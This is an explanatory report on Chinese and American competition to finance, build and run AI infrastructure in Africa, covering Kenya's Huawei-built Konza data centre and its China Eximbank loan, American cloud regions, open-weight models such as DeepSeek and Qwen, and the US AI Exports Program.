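# Chinese and American competition over AI infrastructure in Africa

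## What an AI infrastructure deal is and what the competition is about

Chinese and American companies, backed by their governments, are competing to supply African countries with the electricity, data centres, specialised chips, cloud services and models needed for artificial intelligence. For about ten years, the two powers' technological rivalry in Africa was mostly about mobile phone networks. AfriqueITNews' *Le cloud, nouveau front de la rivalité* (2026) describes how it has since moved to cloud computing, data centres and the submarine cables that carry the continent's data. African governments want this infrastructure, but few can pay for it alone, and many worry about who will control it once it is built.

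An AI infrastructure deal is an agreement to finance, build, supply or run the power, buildings, chips, cloud services or models that AI use depends on. Such deals usually involve companies or investors from more than one country. In November 2026 the American technology company Aedan Looking Glass and the property developer Magnom agreed to develop a $750 million AI data centre in Egypt's new administrative capital. XOL Africa's *US firms partner on $750mn AI data centre in Egypt’s New Capital* (2026) calls both companies American in its headline but describes Magnom as Saudi-backed in the text.

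### Four kinds of control

Ownership, operation, financing and jurisdiction are four separate kinds of control over an AI infrastructure project. The owner can sell the asset or close it. The operator runs it from day to day and holds the passwords. The financier sets conditions on the loan and may have a claim on the asset if the borrower stops paying. Jurisdiction is a government's legal power to give orders to any of these parties.

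Jurisdiction is the least obvious of the four, because two governments can hold it at once. A state may regulate activity on its territory and also its own companies abroad. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) points out that both the United States and China have laws that oblige their companies to hand over data wherever they store it. A data centre in Zambia with a Chinese operator therefore falls under Zambian law because of its location and under Chinese law because of its operator. A legal claim does not guarantee control, which depends on enforcement and on whether the company cooperates.

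Richardson and colleagues collected 775 data-centre projects outside the United States and recorded the nationality of the companies involved. American companies operated 18% of the projects, but these made up 48% of the investment value. Chinese companies operated 8% of the projects, which made up 5% of the value. Their foreign sites were concentrated in South Asia and Africa, including Ghana, Zambia and Senegal. Kenya and Namibia were two of only five countries with both American and Chinese operators. These figures are rough because the search ended in 2024, probably missed Chinese projects, and could not identify any operator for 53% of the entries.

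### The layers of the AI stack

The AI stack is the set of layers that AI needs, from electricity at the bottom to applications at the top. At each layer, different parties hold the four kinds of control.

| Layer | Who can own it | Who can run it | Who can finance it | Whose law applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | State utility, private generator, data-centre developer | The utility or the plant's owner | Development banks, export lenders, the developer | Almost only the host state's |
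| Data-centre building | Government, telecoms company, investment fund | The owner or a specialist company | Investors, development banks, foreign state banks | The host state's, plus that of a foreign operator's home state |
| Chips and servers | Whoever buys them: cloud company, local operator, ministry | The owner or a cloud company | The buyer, or the seller on credit | The host state's, plus the exporting state's controls on sale |
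| Cloud services | The provider | The provider, sometimes with a local partner | The provider, or customers who commit in advance | The host state's and the provider's home state's |
| Models | The developer | The developer, or the user of a downloadable model | The developer's investors | That of the states where the developer and the host computer sit |
| Applications | Local firms, ministries, foreign software companies | Usually the owner | Local budgets, investors, donors | Mostly the host state's |

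*Financing Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Hung, Adan and colleagues, 2026) examines 46 publicly announced African projects from 2019 to 2025, worth $12.7 billion in total. Capital and physical infrastructure took 73% of the funding, but control stayed in the computing layer with a small number of global technology companies. A host country can therefore go into debt for a building and still have little say over the machines inside it.

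Vendor finance is credit that comes with the equipment, from the seller or from a state bank backing the seller, so the host owes money to the same side that supplies the spare parts. A capacity payment is a fixed sum that a buyer promises for reserved computing or power, whether or not the buyer uses it. A government that promises one can carry much of the risk of a data centre it does not own.

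An exporting state has the most power over chips before they are sold and much less afterwards. Washington can refuse an export licence, but it cannot easily recall a chip already installed in Nairobi. Richardson and colleagues therefore see operators as a second means of control that still works once the computers are in place. China has comparable power over raw materials, earlier in the supply chain. According to *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), China produces 98% of the world's primary gallium and does about 90% of its rare earth processing. It restricted gallium exports to the United States after Washington tightened its chip controls in 2023.

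The host state's main tool in the cloud layer is data localisation, a legal duty to store or process certain data inside the country. TechCabal Insights' *Africa's AI sovereignty problem is really an energy problem* reports that Nigeria's 2023 data protection act allows the state to keep sensitive categories of data onshore, and that Kenya requires local copies of personal data. Such a law can bring the servers into the country, to a local cloud region (a group of data centres in one area from which a provider sells computing over the network), but it doesn't change the nationality of the company that runs them.

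A developer that runs an AI model on its own servers can cut off a user's access. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the trained parameters and run the model on their own machines. Once a ministry has downloaded them, neither the developer nor its government can switch the model off, though the ministry still needs chips to run it.

Tanner and colleagues conclude that almost no country can control the full AI stack. Their institutes, Brookings and the Centre for European Policy Studies, receive money from Google and Microsoft, which profit when governments rent AI infrastructure instead of building it. But the conclusion is hard to dispute for Africa, because South Africa is the only African country in their ranking of leaders in each layer of the stack, and it appears only for physical inputs.

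### Africa's starting position

Africa has roughly 18% of the world's people but an estimated 0.6% of its data-centre capacity, while the United States has close to 45% of that capacity, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026). Capacity is measured in megawatts (MW), the power that the computers can draw, and estimates of the African total vary. The Africa Data Centres Association, an industry body, gives 360 MW in operation in its 2026 report, as summarised by ITWeb. Guy Zibi of the research firm Xalam Analytics puts the figure at 500 to 600 MW, according to *Despite Infrastructure Growth, Africa Accounts for Less Than 1% of Global Compute* (Okonji, 2026). The consultancy McKinsey finds that Africa's five largest markets together have less than 500 MW, which is less than France has. All these figures are small, and they may differ because the sources disagree about which server rooms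 to count.

Baker McKenzie expects Africa to have about 1,200 MW of capacity by 2030. The association lists 360 MW in operation, 238 MW under construction and 656 MW in planning, a total of 1,254 MW. On that count, the forecast will come true only if developers finish nearly all the projects now under construction or planned. Even then, the association expects Africa's share of world capacity to hold steady, because other regions are building faster.

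*Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa* (Agbeyangi and Lukose, 2026) cites an industry directory that lists about 256 data centres on the continent, more than half of them in five countries: South Africa (64), Nigeria (28), Kenya (19), Morocco (14) and Egypt (13). Amazon, Microsoft and Google run cloud regions in South Africa. Companies and researchers in most other countries have had to rent computing in Europe or the United States, which adds cost and delay and places their data under foreign law.

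AI chips are even scarcer, and the counts are less reliable. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) gives roughly 15,000 graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing) for the whole continent, fewer than are planned for a single campus in the United Arab Emirates. Strive Masiyiwa, founder of the African technology group Cassava, said in November 2025 that he had gone to Silicon Valley, heard that there were only 80 Nvidia GPUs in Africa, and ordered 12,000 (ITWeb, 2025). If the 15,000 and 12,000 figures are roughly right, Cassava's order makes up most of the continent's total.

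It is unclear how many of the 12,000 GPUs now work. Masiyiwa described them as already in Cape Town, for distribution to five sites, while Hardy Pemhiwa told TechCentral that Cassava would install them over three to four years, starting with 3,000 in South Africa. Cassava's Cape Town machine is 36th in the June 2026 edition of TOP500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers. Its listed core count works out at about 2,000 GPUs, though Cassava may run more than it entered. At the $45,000 to $60,000 per GPU that TechCentral quotes, 12,000 GPUs cost between $540 million and $720 million. *Strategic Geopolitical Competition and Africa's AI Future* (Okolo, 2026) cites a United Nations Development Programme analysis which found that only about 5% of African researchers have the computing power they need.

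Electricity supply limits AI infrastructure in Africa. About 666 million people worldwide lack electricity, most of them in sub-Saharan Africa, according to SEforALL's *Three Numbers That Define AI's Energy Decade*. Data centres in Africa used less than 1 kilowatt-hour per inhabitant in 2024, the lowest figure of any region, compared with a world average of about 50. IEA's *Energy demand from AI* projects that Africa's figure will be slightly less than 2 by 2030. South Africa accounts for around a quarter of the continent's electricity consumption. According to Agbeyangi and Lukose, grids are relatively stable in North Africa, South Africa and Kenya, but daily blackouts are normal in much of West and Central Africa. They argue that this difference often decides where the large technology companies are willing to build.

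### The parties

Chinese companies and the Chinese state work together. Equipment makers and cloud companies such as Huawei and Alibaba sell the technology, state banks lend, and the Digital Silk Road, the digital part of China's Belt and Road Initiative, provides the diplomatic framework. By March 2025, 52 African countries had signed agreements with China under these programmes, according to *The United States, China, and AI Competition in Africa* (Chen and Sukhatme, 2026). China is also the continent's largest bilateral creditor, according to *How China-Africa Relations Are Shaping the Geopolitics of AI* (Ninsiima, 2026). It is especially strong in power supply, the bottom layer of the AI stack. Okolo cites estimates that Chinese firms fund ten times as much new power capacity in Africa as American firms do.

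On the American side, companies have led and the government has followed. Nvidia sells the chips, while Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell cloud services. The US government has recently become more active through the Commerce Department's American AI Exports Program and the Development Finance Corporation, a federal lender and investor that announced a large investment in African digital networks in November 2026 (Schutters, *US-China battle for African connectivity comes to Cape Town*, 2026). The State Department's Africa bureau counts 37 commercial deals worth $25.67 billion since the start of President Trump's second term (ChinaTechNews, *US beats China on Africa data centers and AI infrastructure deals*, 2026), but that total covers commercial deals in general, not just AI.

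Gulf investors have capital and do not consistently side with either China or the United States. The United Arab Emirates announced a $1 billion programme for AI in Africa in November 2025 and has agreed with Ghana on a $1 billion innovation hub. The Emirati AI company G42 is Microsoft's partner in a geothermal-powered data centre planned for Kenya. In September 2026, the Saudi firm Vision Invest joined the Africa Finance Corporation in investing $300 million in WIOCC, an African network company (Developing Telecoms, *WIOCC bags US$300m investment from AFC and Vision Invest*, 2026).

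WIOCC's other shareholders include telecoms companies from Uganda, Djibouti, Botswana and Kenya. WIOCC and Cassava are both African operators that buy, build and borrow on their own account. Governments also have their own positions. Nigeria, Egypt and Kenya have published draft AI policies that treat dependence on American technology companies as a threat to security and sovereignty, iAfrica reported. South Africa reached the same conclusion in a draft that it withdrew in April 2026, after AI tools used to write it had invented citations. Washington warns about dependence on China, but these four countries, the largest technology markets in Africa, were worried about Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta. Chen and Sukhatme call the resulting practice "mix and match", in which American start-up capital and research partnerships are combined with Chinese infrastructure and training.

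### The argument

Much of the commentary on this competition takes for granted that whoever builds Africa's AI infrastructure will gain political influence. Africa Confidential's *Who governs Africa’s algorithms?* (2026) puts it bluntly: Gulf states, Beijing and Washington "are buying influence". The Institute for Security Studies, an African research institute, is more careful and writes that owners and hosts of key AI infrastructure *could* use their control for strategic, economic or political ends. Spelled out, the argument has four links:

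1. The parties build the project they announced.
2. The finished project makes the host country depend on its supplier. The usual mechanism is lock-in, where changing supplier costs the customer more than staying.
3. Dependence gives the supplier's government leverage, meaning the ability to change what the host does by threatening a loss, or offering a gain, that the host cannot easily get or make good elsewhere.
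4. Leverage changes the security standards that the host adopts and the AI governance coalitions that it joins.

Each link depends on the one before it, so modest doubts add up quickly. If each of the four has a 70% chance of holding, given the earlier ones, the whole chain has about a 24% chance. The last link is also hard to establish. A government that buys Chinese servers and votes with China may do both because it owes China money or already agrees with it, in which case the servers did not cause the vote. The same applies to a government that buys American chips and backs an American initiative.

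Outside powers care about the outcome largely because African states hold 54 of the 193 votes in the United Nations General Assembly, or 28%. The United States and China both sponsored resolutions on AI in the Assembly in 2024. A power that could count on half of the African states would have 27 votes, as many as the European Union.

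## How Chinese-backed projects are financed and built

A Chinese-backed data centre in Africa usually begins with a contract between a ministry and a Chinese company. A Chinese state bank then lends the government the money and often pays the company directly. Kenya's national data centre is the best case to trace, because Kenya publishes a register of its debts and an audit of the agency that owns the building. The data centre is in Konza Technopolis, a technology city the government is building on the road from Nairobi to Mombasa.

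### Konza from contract to handover

Huawei and Kenya's ICT ministry proposed the Konza data project together in 2017 and signed a commercial contract that June. In April 2019, 22 months later, Kenya's finance ministry borrowed 1.225 billion yuan to pay for the contract from the Export-Import Bank of China (China Eximbank), a state bank that finances Chinese exports and projects abroad. The loan terms appear in *China Eximbank provides RMB 1.225 billion government concessional loan for Konza Data*, an entry in the database of Chinese state finance kept by AidData, an American research group. Chinese concessional loans, which have easier terms than market loans, generally require a Chinese main contractor, so borrowers normally choose the contractor first.

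The $159.9 million contract covers a data centre, a backup site, 23,000 virtual desktops (office computers whose software runs on a central server), 130 video-conferencing boards and network upgrades, according to the Konza Technopolis Development Authority's *Annual Report and Financial Statements* (2026). It also includes "smart city" equipment such as traffic systems, cameras and public Wi-Fi.

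China Eximbank paid Huawei directly. This makes it harder for a government to divert the loan, but also harder for Kenya to check the spending. Kenya's Auditor-General, Nancy Gathungu, questioned KSh 4.4 billion of these payments because the lender could not produce documents to validate them, according to Mwanaspoti's *Audit flags Sh4.4bn Konza smart city job payment*.

The Konza Technopolis Development Authority gives total spending on the project as $78.56 million in one table, but its balance sheet carries the project at KSh 19.3 billion, or about $149 million. The larger figure is more plausible because the Authority also reports that the project is 92% complete. The Authority reports spending KSh 5 billion on the project in the year to June 2025, but Kenya's National Treasury recorded only KSh 2 billion of new drawings that year on all of China Eximbank's loans to the country. Some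 of the gap may be money from Kenya's own budget, and some may be due to timing.

Huawei finished the first phase of the data centre in July 2020, and Kenya expected the whole project to be ready by June 2022. The Authority now gives June 2027 as the end date. The data centre itself is complete, and most of the remaining work is on the smart-city equipment.

Like Chinese contractors, the Italian company ICM has run late at Konza. It built the roads, water supply and power lines under a $391.9 million contract that included financing. It handed them over in May 2024, but an entrance security building and a transport hub were still incomplete in November 2025. South Korea's export-import bank has signed a loan for a digital media district on the same site. Kenya is therefore using export finance from at least three countries in one new city, and the Chinese contract is less than half the size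 of the Italian one.

The Authority took over the data centre's assets in June 2025. The Auditor-General found that the asset register left out items from the contractor and gave no serial numbers for computer equipment. An owner without a complete list of its equipment will struggle to plan repairs or get competing bids for maintenance.

Kenya owns and runs the data centre, while China Eximbank holds the debt. By June 2025 the Authority had moved 96 government services onto the centre's cloud, above its target of 60, but had filled only 82 of its 187 approved posts. In the year to June 2025, the centre earned KSh 127 million and cost KSh 188 million to run, a loss of KSh 61 million, after a surplus of about KSh 17 million the year before. The Auditor-General questioned whether Kenya was getting value for money and whether the centre's pricing could sustain it.

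The loan paid for construction and equipment, but Kenya has to find the money for maintenance and expansion. The government set aside KSh 3.1 billion for smart cities and the existing data centre in 2025–26, according to TechTrendsKE's *Konza’s Data Centre Was Built for the State* (2026). In December 2025 it approved a feasibility review of a plan for a private investor to finance and expand the centre, run it for a fixed period and then hand it back. That investor would compete with several private data centres that already operate in Kenya. Servers typically last five to seven years, so Kenya will still be repaying the loan long after it has replaced the first ones.

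### What Kenya repays each year

The loan runs for 19.5 years at a fixed interest rate of 2%, with a commitment fee of 0.5%. Kenya repays no principal during the seven-year grace period. The first repayment fell due on 31 March 2026 and the last is due in September 2038.

The repayment period, from 2026 to 2038, allows for 26 half-yearly instalments. If they are equal, each would repay about 47 million yuan of principal, or 94 million yuan a year. Interest would add about 24 million yuan in 2026 but little more than 1 million yuan in 2038, because it falls as the debt shrinks. Kenya would therefore pay roughly 118 million yuan in the first year and 96 million yuan in the last. At the exchange rates Kenya's National Treasury used in June 2025, those payments equal about KSh 2.1 billion ($16.5 million) and KSh 1.7 billion ($13.3 million).

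This estimate assumes that Kenya draws the whole loan and keeps to the original schedule. Actual payments may differ because, according to AidData, Kenya's debt restructuring agreements covered this loan. The data centre's entire revenue in the year to June 2025, before running costs, would cover about 6% of the payments due in 2026, so taxpayers will repay almost all of the loan.

AidData puts the loan's grant element at 55.6%. The grant element is the share of a loan that amounts to a gift because the borrower pays less interest than it otherwise would. It depends heavily on the interest rate chosen for comparison, and AidData's figure matches a rate of 10%. At 5%, the rate the International Monetary Fund uses, the grant element is about 28%, below the 35% the Fund requires to call a loan concessional. A rate of 10% is arguably closer to what Kenya would otherwise pay, since the dollar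 bond it sold in February 2024 paid 9.75%.

AidData lists no collateral for the Konza loan. The borrower is the Kenyan government, so the lender relies on the state's general promise to pay. China Eximbank required more security for a 2012 loan to extend Kenya's national fibre-optic network, also at 2%, over 20.5 years. AidData reports that the agreement required all revenue from the new phase to go into a dedicated account, which held KSh 335 million at the end of 2021. Such an account gives the lender a pool of money that the borrower cannot easily spend on something else.

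### What Chinese companies have built

Mobile networks are the largest part of the Chinese-built infrastructure. Huawei alone has built about 70% of Africa's 4G networks, according to *China’s Digital Silk Road tightens grip on Africa* (Akwagyiram, 2026). Akwagyiram attributes this to credit from Chinese state banks, which lets Chinese companies undercut Western competitors on equipment, services and financing. Most Africans who use a chatbot reach it over a mobile connection, though the networks themselves contain no AI.

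National data centres are the next largest group. Huawei has built or is building them in at least ten African countries, according to Bagwandeen in *Huawei*. She describes a package in which Huawei supplies the buildings, equipment and services and brings in loans from Chinese state banks.

Governments had their own reasons for wanting these data centres, and Senegal's was to rely less on foreign hosts. It took a Chinese loan for its centre at Diamniadio, which Huawei built and which opened in June 2021. President Macky Sall then ordered the government to move all state data there, including data held abroad. Cheikh Bakhoum, head of the state agency Sénégal Numérique, said the centre would let Senegal "better control its destiny".

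Diamniadio's finances are much less clear than Konza's. Bagwandeen gives the cost as $18.2 million, which looks like a conversion error, since the reported price of 46 billion CFA francs is about €70 million. A Boston University database lists a Chinese loan of $148 million for the centre in 2021. For an earlier loan, AidData had to assume the interest rate and repayment period.

| Layer | Project | Status |
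|---|---|---|
| Power | Huawei-built solar plant at Konabeng, Cameroon | Completed |
| Networks | Huawei-built 4G networks, about 70% of Africa's total | Operating |
| Networks | Extension of Kenya's national fibre-optic network | Operating |
| Networks | Third phase of Senegal's government fibre network | 70% complete at AidData's last report |
| National data centres | Konza, Kenya | Data centre operating; smart-city works under construction |
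| National data centres | Diamniadio, Senegal | Operating since 2021 |
| National data centres | Huawei-built centres in Cameroon, Egypt, Ghana, Mozambique, Nigeria, South Africa, Tanzania and Zimbabwe | Some operating, some under construction when Bagwandeen wrote |
| Cloud services | Huawei Cloud regions in Johannesburg and Cairo | Operating since 2019 and 2024 |
| Cloud services | Alibaba Cloud in South Africa, through the local company BCX | Announced in 2022 |
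| Several layers | Huawei's plan to invest more than $300 million in African data centres and cybersecurity by the end of 2026 | Announced |

Unlike national data centres, Huawei's cloud regions don't require a government to borrow, because Huawei owns the service and sells computing to any customer. Alibaba has made a smaller commitment in South Africa, where BCX, a subsidiary of the telecoms company Telkom, agreed to sell Alibaba's cloud services.

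AI equipment is the smallest part of what China has supplied in Africa. Huawei makes the Ascend series, the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's AI chips, but the equipment list for Konza does not mention any. Kenya and Senegal planned their centres before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and designed them mainly to store government records and run ordinary software. The centres would need more chips to do much AI work. Cassava placed the continent's best-known order for AI chips with Nvidia. China's advantage in Africa therefore lies mostly in the underlying infrastructure rather than in AI itself.

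Existing infrastructure still affects what governments buy next. Bulelani Jili of Georgetown University argues that AI tools are "layered onto these infrastructures", particularly in public security, transport and administration, according to The Star's *Africa emerges as new arena in US-China competition over artificial intelligence*. A city that already has Huawei cameras and a Huawei network can add Huawei's analysis software with little extra work.

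### The Digital Silk Road and the fall in lending

The Digital Silk Road is the common name for these projects. China's government introduced the idea in 2015 as an "information silk road". The initiative has no budget or formal membership of its own. The money comes from state banks, aid budgets and the companies themselves, so it is hard to tell from the name alone who pays for a project or on what terms.

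China makes more specific promises through the Forum on China-Africa Cooperation, which brings Chinese and African leaders together every three years. The current plan, adopted in Beijing in September 2024, covers 2025 to 2027. In it, China promised 360 billion yuan (about $50 billion), including 210 billion yuan in credit lines. It also promised a joint centre for digital technology and 20 digital demonstration projects. On AI, the plan offers cooperation and training in general terms, without a fixed amount of money or computing power.

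China's lending to Africa has fallen even as its promises have grown. Chinese loans to African governments and state companies peaked at about $28 billion in 2016 and were below $5 billion in 2023, according to Boston University's database. To use the promised credit lines in full, China would have to lend nearly $10 billion a year, about twice what it lent in 2023.

Kenya's accounts show the same decline in lending. In the year to June 2025, Kenya repaid KSh 88.6 billion of principal to China Eximbank and drew KSh 2 billion in new loans, according to its National Treasury. Most of the state-financed projects in the table date from the years of heavy lending, and a government that wants a project like Konza today may not be offered the same financing. Huawei's own plan to invest $300 million across the continent is a small substitute, worth less than twice the Konza contract.

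### Patient finance or costly reliance

Supporters of the Chinese model see it as patient finance that nobody else will offer. Konza fits this view, since no commercial investor would have lent Kenya money for nearly 20 years at 2% to build a data centre that does not cover its running costs. Akwagyiram points out that Western developers pay more to borrow because lenders see Africa as risky, and then have to make a profit from customers with little money to spend.

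China Eximbank has also relaxed its terms. When Kenya struggled with its railway loans, the bank converted them into yuan, removed its profit margin, granted a new four-year grace period and extended repayment by six years. AidData's *Kenya’s switch to Chinese RMB denominated-debt was a restructuring in disguise* estimates that similar terms would save Ethiopia about $778 million in today's money on its railway debt.

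Critics of Chinese-backed projects warn of debt and reliance on a few companies. The concern about debt is weak for data centres, at least in Kenya. The country owed China Eximbank KSh 651 billion in June 2025, or 12% of the central government's external debt. The full Konza loan would be about KSh 22 billion, or 0.4% of that external debt. Railways and other large works account for far more of Kenya's debt. Whether a creditor can use such debts to apply political pressure is a separate question.

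The risk to Kenya's budget is small but real. At Konza, China Eximbank bears the risk that Kenya will default, but Kenya bears the risk that the data centre will fail to attract customers, because it owes the same instalments either way. Akwagyiram's description of the Chinese approach as shifting risk from African treasuries to Chinese lenders is therefore only partly true of this project.

The critics' stronger argument is that African governments will depend on a small number of firms for maintenance, upgrades and training, as Akwagyiram notes. Ordinary weaknesses can create this dependence, such as the staff shortage and incomplete equipment list at Konza. The argument has limits, however, because Kenya is looking for a private investor to expand the Konza centre, and the plan does not reserve that role for Huawei.

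### DeepSeek and Qwen

Chinese AI models have spread in Africa without state loans or building contracts. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a free chatbot, which required no credit card, and an open-weight model, which anyone may use and change under its licence. Huawei and other Chinese companies promoted DeepSeek in Africa through partnerships and telecoms services, according to Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026). DeepSeek can cut off users of the chatbot, but not those who have downloaded the model.

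Microsoft estimates that DeepSeek use in Africa is two to four times as high as in other regions. This has become the standard figure for Chinese AI in Africa, but it doesn't show how many Africans use DeepSeek. That number is probably small, because few Africans use any AI tool. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) puts AI use at 10.1% of the working-age population in Nigeria and 8.7% in Kenya, as iAfrica reports. If DeepSeek had a fifth of Kenya's AI users, fewer than 2% of working-age Kenyans would be using it.

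The method adds more uncertainty. Microsoft starts with anonymised data on how people use its own products, then adjusts for each country's mix of devices and operating systems, internet access and population. These adjustments matter more in Africa than in Europe because most Africans go online by phone, and Microsoft's software runs mainly on personal computers. The *AI Diffusion Technical Report* (2025), which explains the approach, acknowledges that consistent data on AI use by country are scarce. Microsoft's estimate may be the best available, but it could still be far off.

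Microsoft also competes with DeepSeek through its AI assistant, Copilot, and its large stake in OpenAI. Its president, Brad Smith, used the African findings to warn that Chinese companies were outpacing American ones outside the West with cheap open models and large state subsidies, according to the Financial Times' *Microsoft warns that China is winning AI race outside the west* (2026). Microsoft benefits if Washington takes the threat seriously and supports American exports. The estimate may still be accurate, but a researcher without a stake in the market should check it before governments base policy on it.

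Qwen, Alibaba's family of open-weight models, is harder to track because developers often build their own products on it, and Microsoft's African estimate covers only DeepSeek. In Uganda, the non-profit Sunbird AI built its Sunflower models for Ugandan languages on Qwen, but their use would probably not be counted as Chinese in usage data like Microsoft's.

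## How American-backed projects are financed and sold

American companies usually rent out AI infrastructure in Africa as a service. A company such as Amazon builds a data centre with its own money, keeps ownership of it and charges for computing by the hour. The host government doesn't sign a construction contract or take out a 20-year loan, so it risks much less public money than Kenya does at Konza. The drawback is that the company decides where to build, and it builds where it expects enough paying customers.

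### Where a cloud company builds

The choice of location depends mainly on how busy the machines will be. An AI chip loses most of its value within about five years, whether or not anyone uses it. If a company buys a GPU for $50,000, borrows the full price at 15% a year and repays it in equal instalments over five years, the chip costs about $14,900 a year. To cover that cost, the company must charge $2.13 an hour if customers rent the chip for 80% of the hours in a year, or $5.68 if they rent it for 30%. These prices exclude electricity, the building and staff.

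A low interest rate does not make up for idle machines. At 2%, the rate on Kenya's Konza loan, the same chip costs about $10,600 a year. If it is used 30% of the time, its owner must charge $4.04 an hour, nearly twice the price of a busy chip financed at the higher rate. A cloud company that doubts it can fill its machines in a country therefore has good reason to serve that country from elsewhere, even if it can borrow cheaply.

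Customers can reduce this risk by committing in advance. A bank might sign a multi-year contract, and a government can offer a capacity payment. Kenya's government balked at long-term guarantees for the data centre that Microsoft and G42 planned there, according to the Atlantic Council. A data localisation law can also create demand without a public guarantee.

### What American companies run and have promised

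In South Africa, Microsoft opened cloud regions in Johannesburg and Cape Town in March 2019, Amazon opened one in Cape Town in April 2020, and Google opened one in Johannesburg in January 2024. The sums below come mainly from the companies' own announcements and are not strictly comparable, because some include running costs as well as construction.

| Company | Country | Project | Announced sum | Status |
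|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | South Africa | Cloud regions in Johannesburg and Cape Town | 5.4 billion rand (about $300 million) by the end of 2027, after 20.4 billion rand in the previous three years | Operating |
| Amazon | South Africa | Cloud region in Cape Town | 30.4 billion rand (about $1.7 billion) by 2029 | Operating |
| Amazon | Nigeria | Small extension of its cloud in Lagos | Not separately stated | Operating |
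| Google | South Africa | Cloud region in Johannesburg | Google promised $1 billion for Africa as a whole in 2021 | Operating |
| Microsoft and G42 | Kenya | Geothermal-powered data centre | $1 billion | Stalled |
| OpenAI and the Gates Foundation | Rwanda, then other countries | AI tools for 1,000 primary health clinics by 2028 | $50 million | Announced January 2026 |
| Anthropic | Rwanda | Three-year memorandum on health, education and public services | Usage credits and training | Signed February 2026 |
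| Convalt Energy | Lesotho | Data centre and hydropower plant | $6.2 billion | Agreed |

Competition is strongest in South Africa, where customers are already least likely to depend on one supplier because they can choose between at least four foreign cloud providers, including Huawei with its Johannesburg region. Most other African countries have no foreign cloud region.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's agreements in Rwanda don't include a data centre. Both companies offer software, training and access to models that run on computers they own or rent. This is cheap for Rwanda and quick to start, but the companies or the US government can withdraw the service. In June 2026 Washington used export controls to shut off access to Anthropic's latest models, then restored it 18 days later, according to Lawfare.

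### Public money behind private deals

The US government mostly supports deals that companies bring to it. The Export-Import Bank of the United States (EXIM) lends to foreign buyers of American goods or guarantees their loans, while the Development Finance Corporation backs private projects. In September 2026 Washington approved $414 million in financing for a uranium project in Niger and hundreds of millions of dollars for digital infrastructure providers, according to *US approves Africa investments as it challenges China’s influence* (Gonzalez, 2026).

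The State Department has also opened a $500 million competition for projects in critical minerals and commercial diplomacy in Africa. *The Trump Administration Is Betting on Commercial Diplomacy* (Swift, 2026) reported that the department planned to name the first winners by the end of November. AI infrastructure projects must compete with mining projects for this money and for officials' attention.

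American embassies help companies win contracts. In Gabon, the embassy helped American companies win $600 million of business in 2025, according to the Fox News report that ChinaTechNews republished. That total covers all American business in the country, so the share that went to AI infrastructure may be small. In Angola, the State Department announced in June 2025 that the American company Cybastion would invest $170 million in digital infrastructure with the state operator Angola Telecom. Contracts like this are closer in size to Konza than to the billion-dollar campuses that get most of the press coverage. They also cover much the same things as the Chinese contracts, such as government networks and cybersecurity.

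American support depends on politics in Washington. On 24 September 2026, a joint African Union and United States working group on infrastructure presented its first list of projects to American investors, including railways, ports, dams and data centres. Six weeks later, Democrats won both houses of Congress. Joseph Sany, in an Institute for Security Studies analysis carried by allAfrica (2026), points out that such projects take decades to pay off, while American electoral cycles last two to four years. He recommends that Congress write the partnership into law and that African financiers become co-owners.

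EXIM's charter is also due to expire in 2026, seven years after Congress last renewed it. *Reauthorizing EXIM to Build Jobs in the United States and Africa* (Stanley, 2026) treats the next renewal as a chance to coordinate American trade and investment tools for the continent. Political continuity doesn't guarantee steady finance either, since China's lending to Africa fell sharply after 2016 without any change of ruling party.

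### The American AI Exports Program

The US government's main attempt to organise these sales is the American AI Exports Program, which the Commerce Department now calls the American SI Exports Program, for "Super Intelligence". President Trump ordered it on 23 July 2025 in Executive Order 14320, "Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack". The order gave Commerce 90 days to set up the program, and Commerce launched it on 21 October, according to the law firm Baker Botts. Beyond sales, the order's goal is that American AI "technologies, standards, and governance models are adopted worldwide", as quoted by CyberScoop.

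Commerce published the rules in April 2026 as a call for proposals in the Federal Register (2026). It invited companies to form "pre-set consortia", standing teams that offer a complete package without needing a particular buyer. Each consortium has to cover five layers:

1. AI hardware and related infrastructure, including chips, servers, storage, networking and cloud services
2. Data pipelines and labelling systems, which prepare data for use in AI models
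3. AI models and systems
4. Security for the models and systems
5. Applications for particular uses, such as health care, farming or government administration

Electricity is not on the list of requirements, though applicants could choose to describe energy and fibre-optic connections. This may not matter much to a buyer in South Africa or Morocco. But in countries with daily blackouts, a consortium can meet every requirement without providing the electricity a buyer needs first.

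#### The 51% test and the bar on Chinese firms

Commerce presumes that the hardware in a package is American enough if US content makes up at least 51% of its total value. US content means value from manufacturing in the United States, including American inputs, assembly and related services. This could count against AI chips, because Nvidia designs its chips in the United States but has relied heavily on factories in Taiwan to make them. A package that meets the threshold can still be rejected on national-interest grounds, and Commerce can accept one that falls short.

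Commerce is stricter about companies from a "country of concern", a legal category that includes China. These companies, and any in which they hold a majority, can't be members, subcontractors or local partners of a consortium. The Atlantic Council describes this as a bar on every layer. The rules are looser for equipment. A consortium must disclose hardware from a Chinese supplier but is not automatically disqualified for using it. The rules also don't restrict the buyer's existing network, so a country whose mobile network Huawei built can still buy an American package.

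The rules on models may cause more difficulty in Africa. Commerce will not accept a package containing an open-weight model from a Chinese developer, which excludes DeepSeek and Qwen. It is less clear whether the rule also excludes models that African organisations have built on Chinese ones, such as Sunbird AI's Sunflower. An American consortium that wanted to serve Ugandan farmers might have to leave out the models best suited to their languages, or ask Commerce for a ruling.

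African companies can take part as local partners. The Commerce Department can also name a foreign company a "National Champion Enterprise", which allows it to be the main hardware supplier or to provide the models. This exception applies only in the company's home country, so operators that work in many countries, such as Cassava and WIOCC, could not use it to be the main hardware supplier across the continent.

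#### What designation gives a company

Designation puts a package on a "menu" that American officials present to foreign buyers. Companies on the menu get priority in meetings with foreign governments, in the processing of export licences and in referrals to federal lenders. The U.S. Department of Commerce's web page *AI Consortia* lists "priority access to federal financing" among the benefits, but the rules in the Federal Register notice offer only priority referrals, subject to each lender's own standards, and guarantee neither a loan nor a licence.

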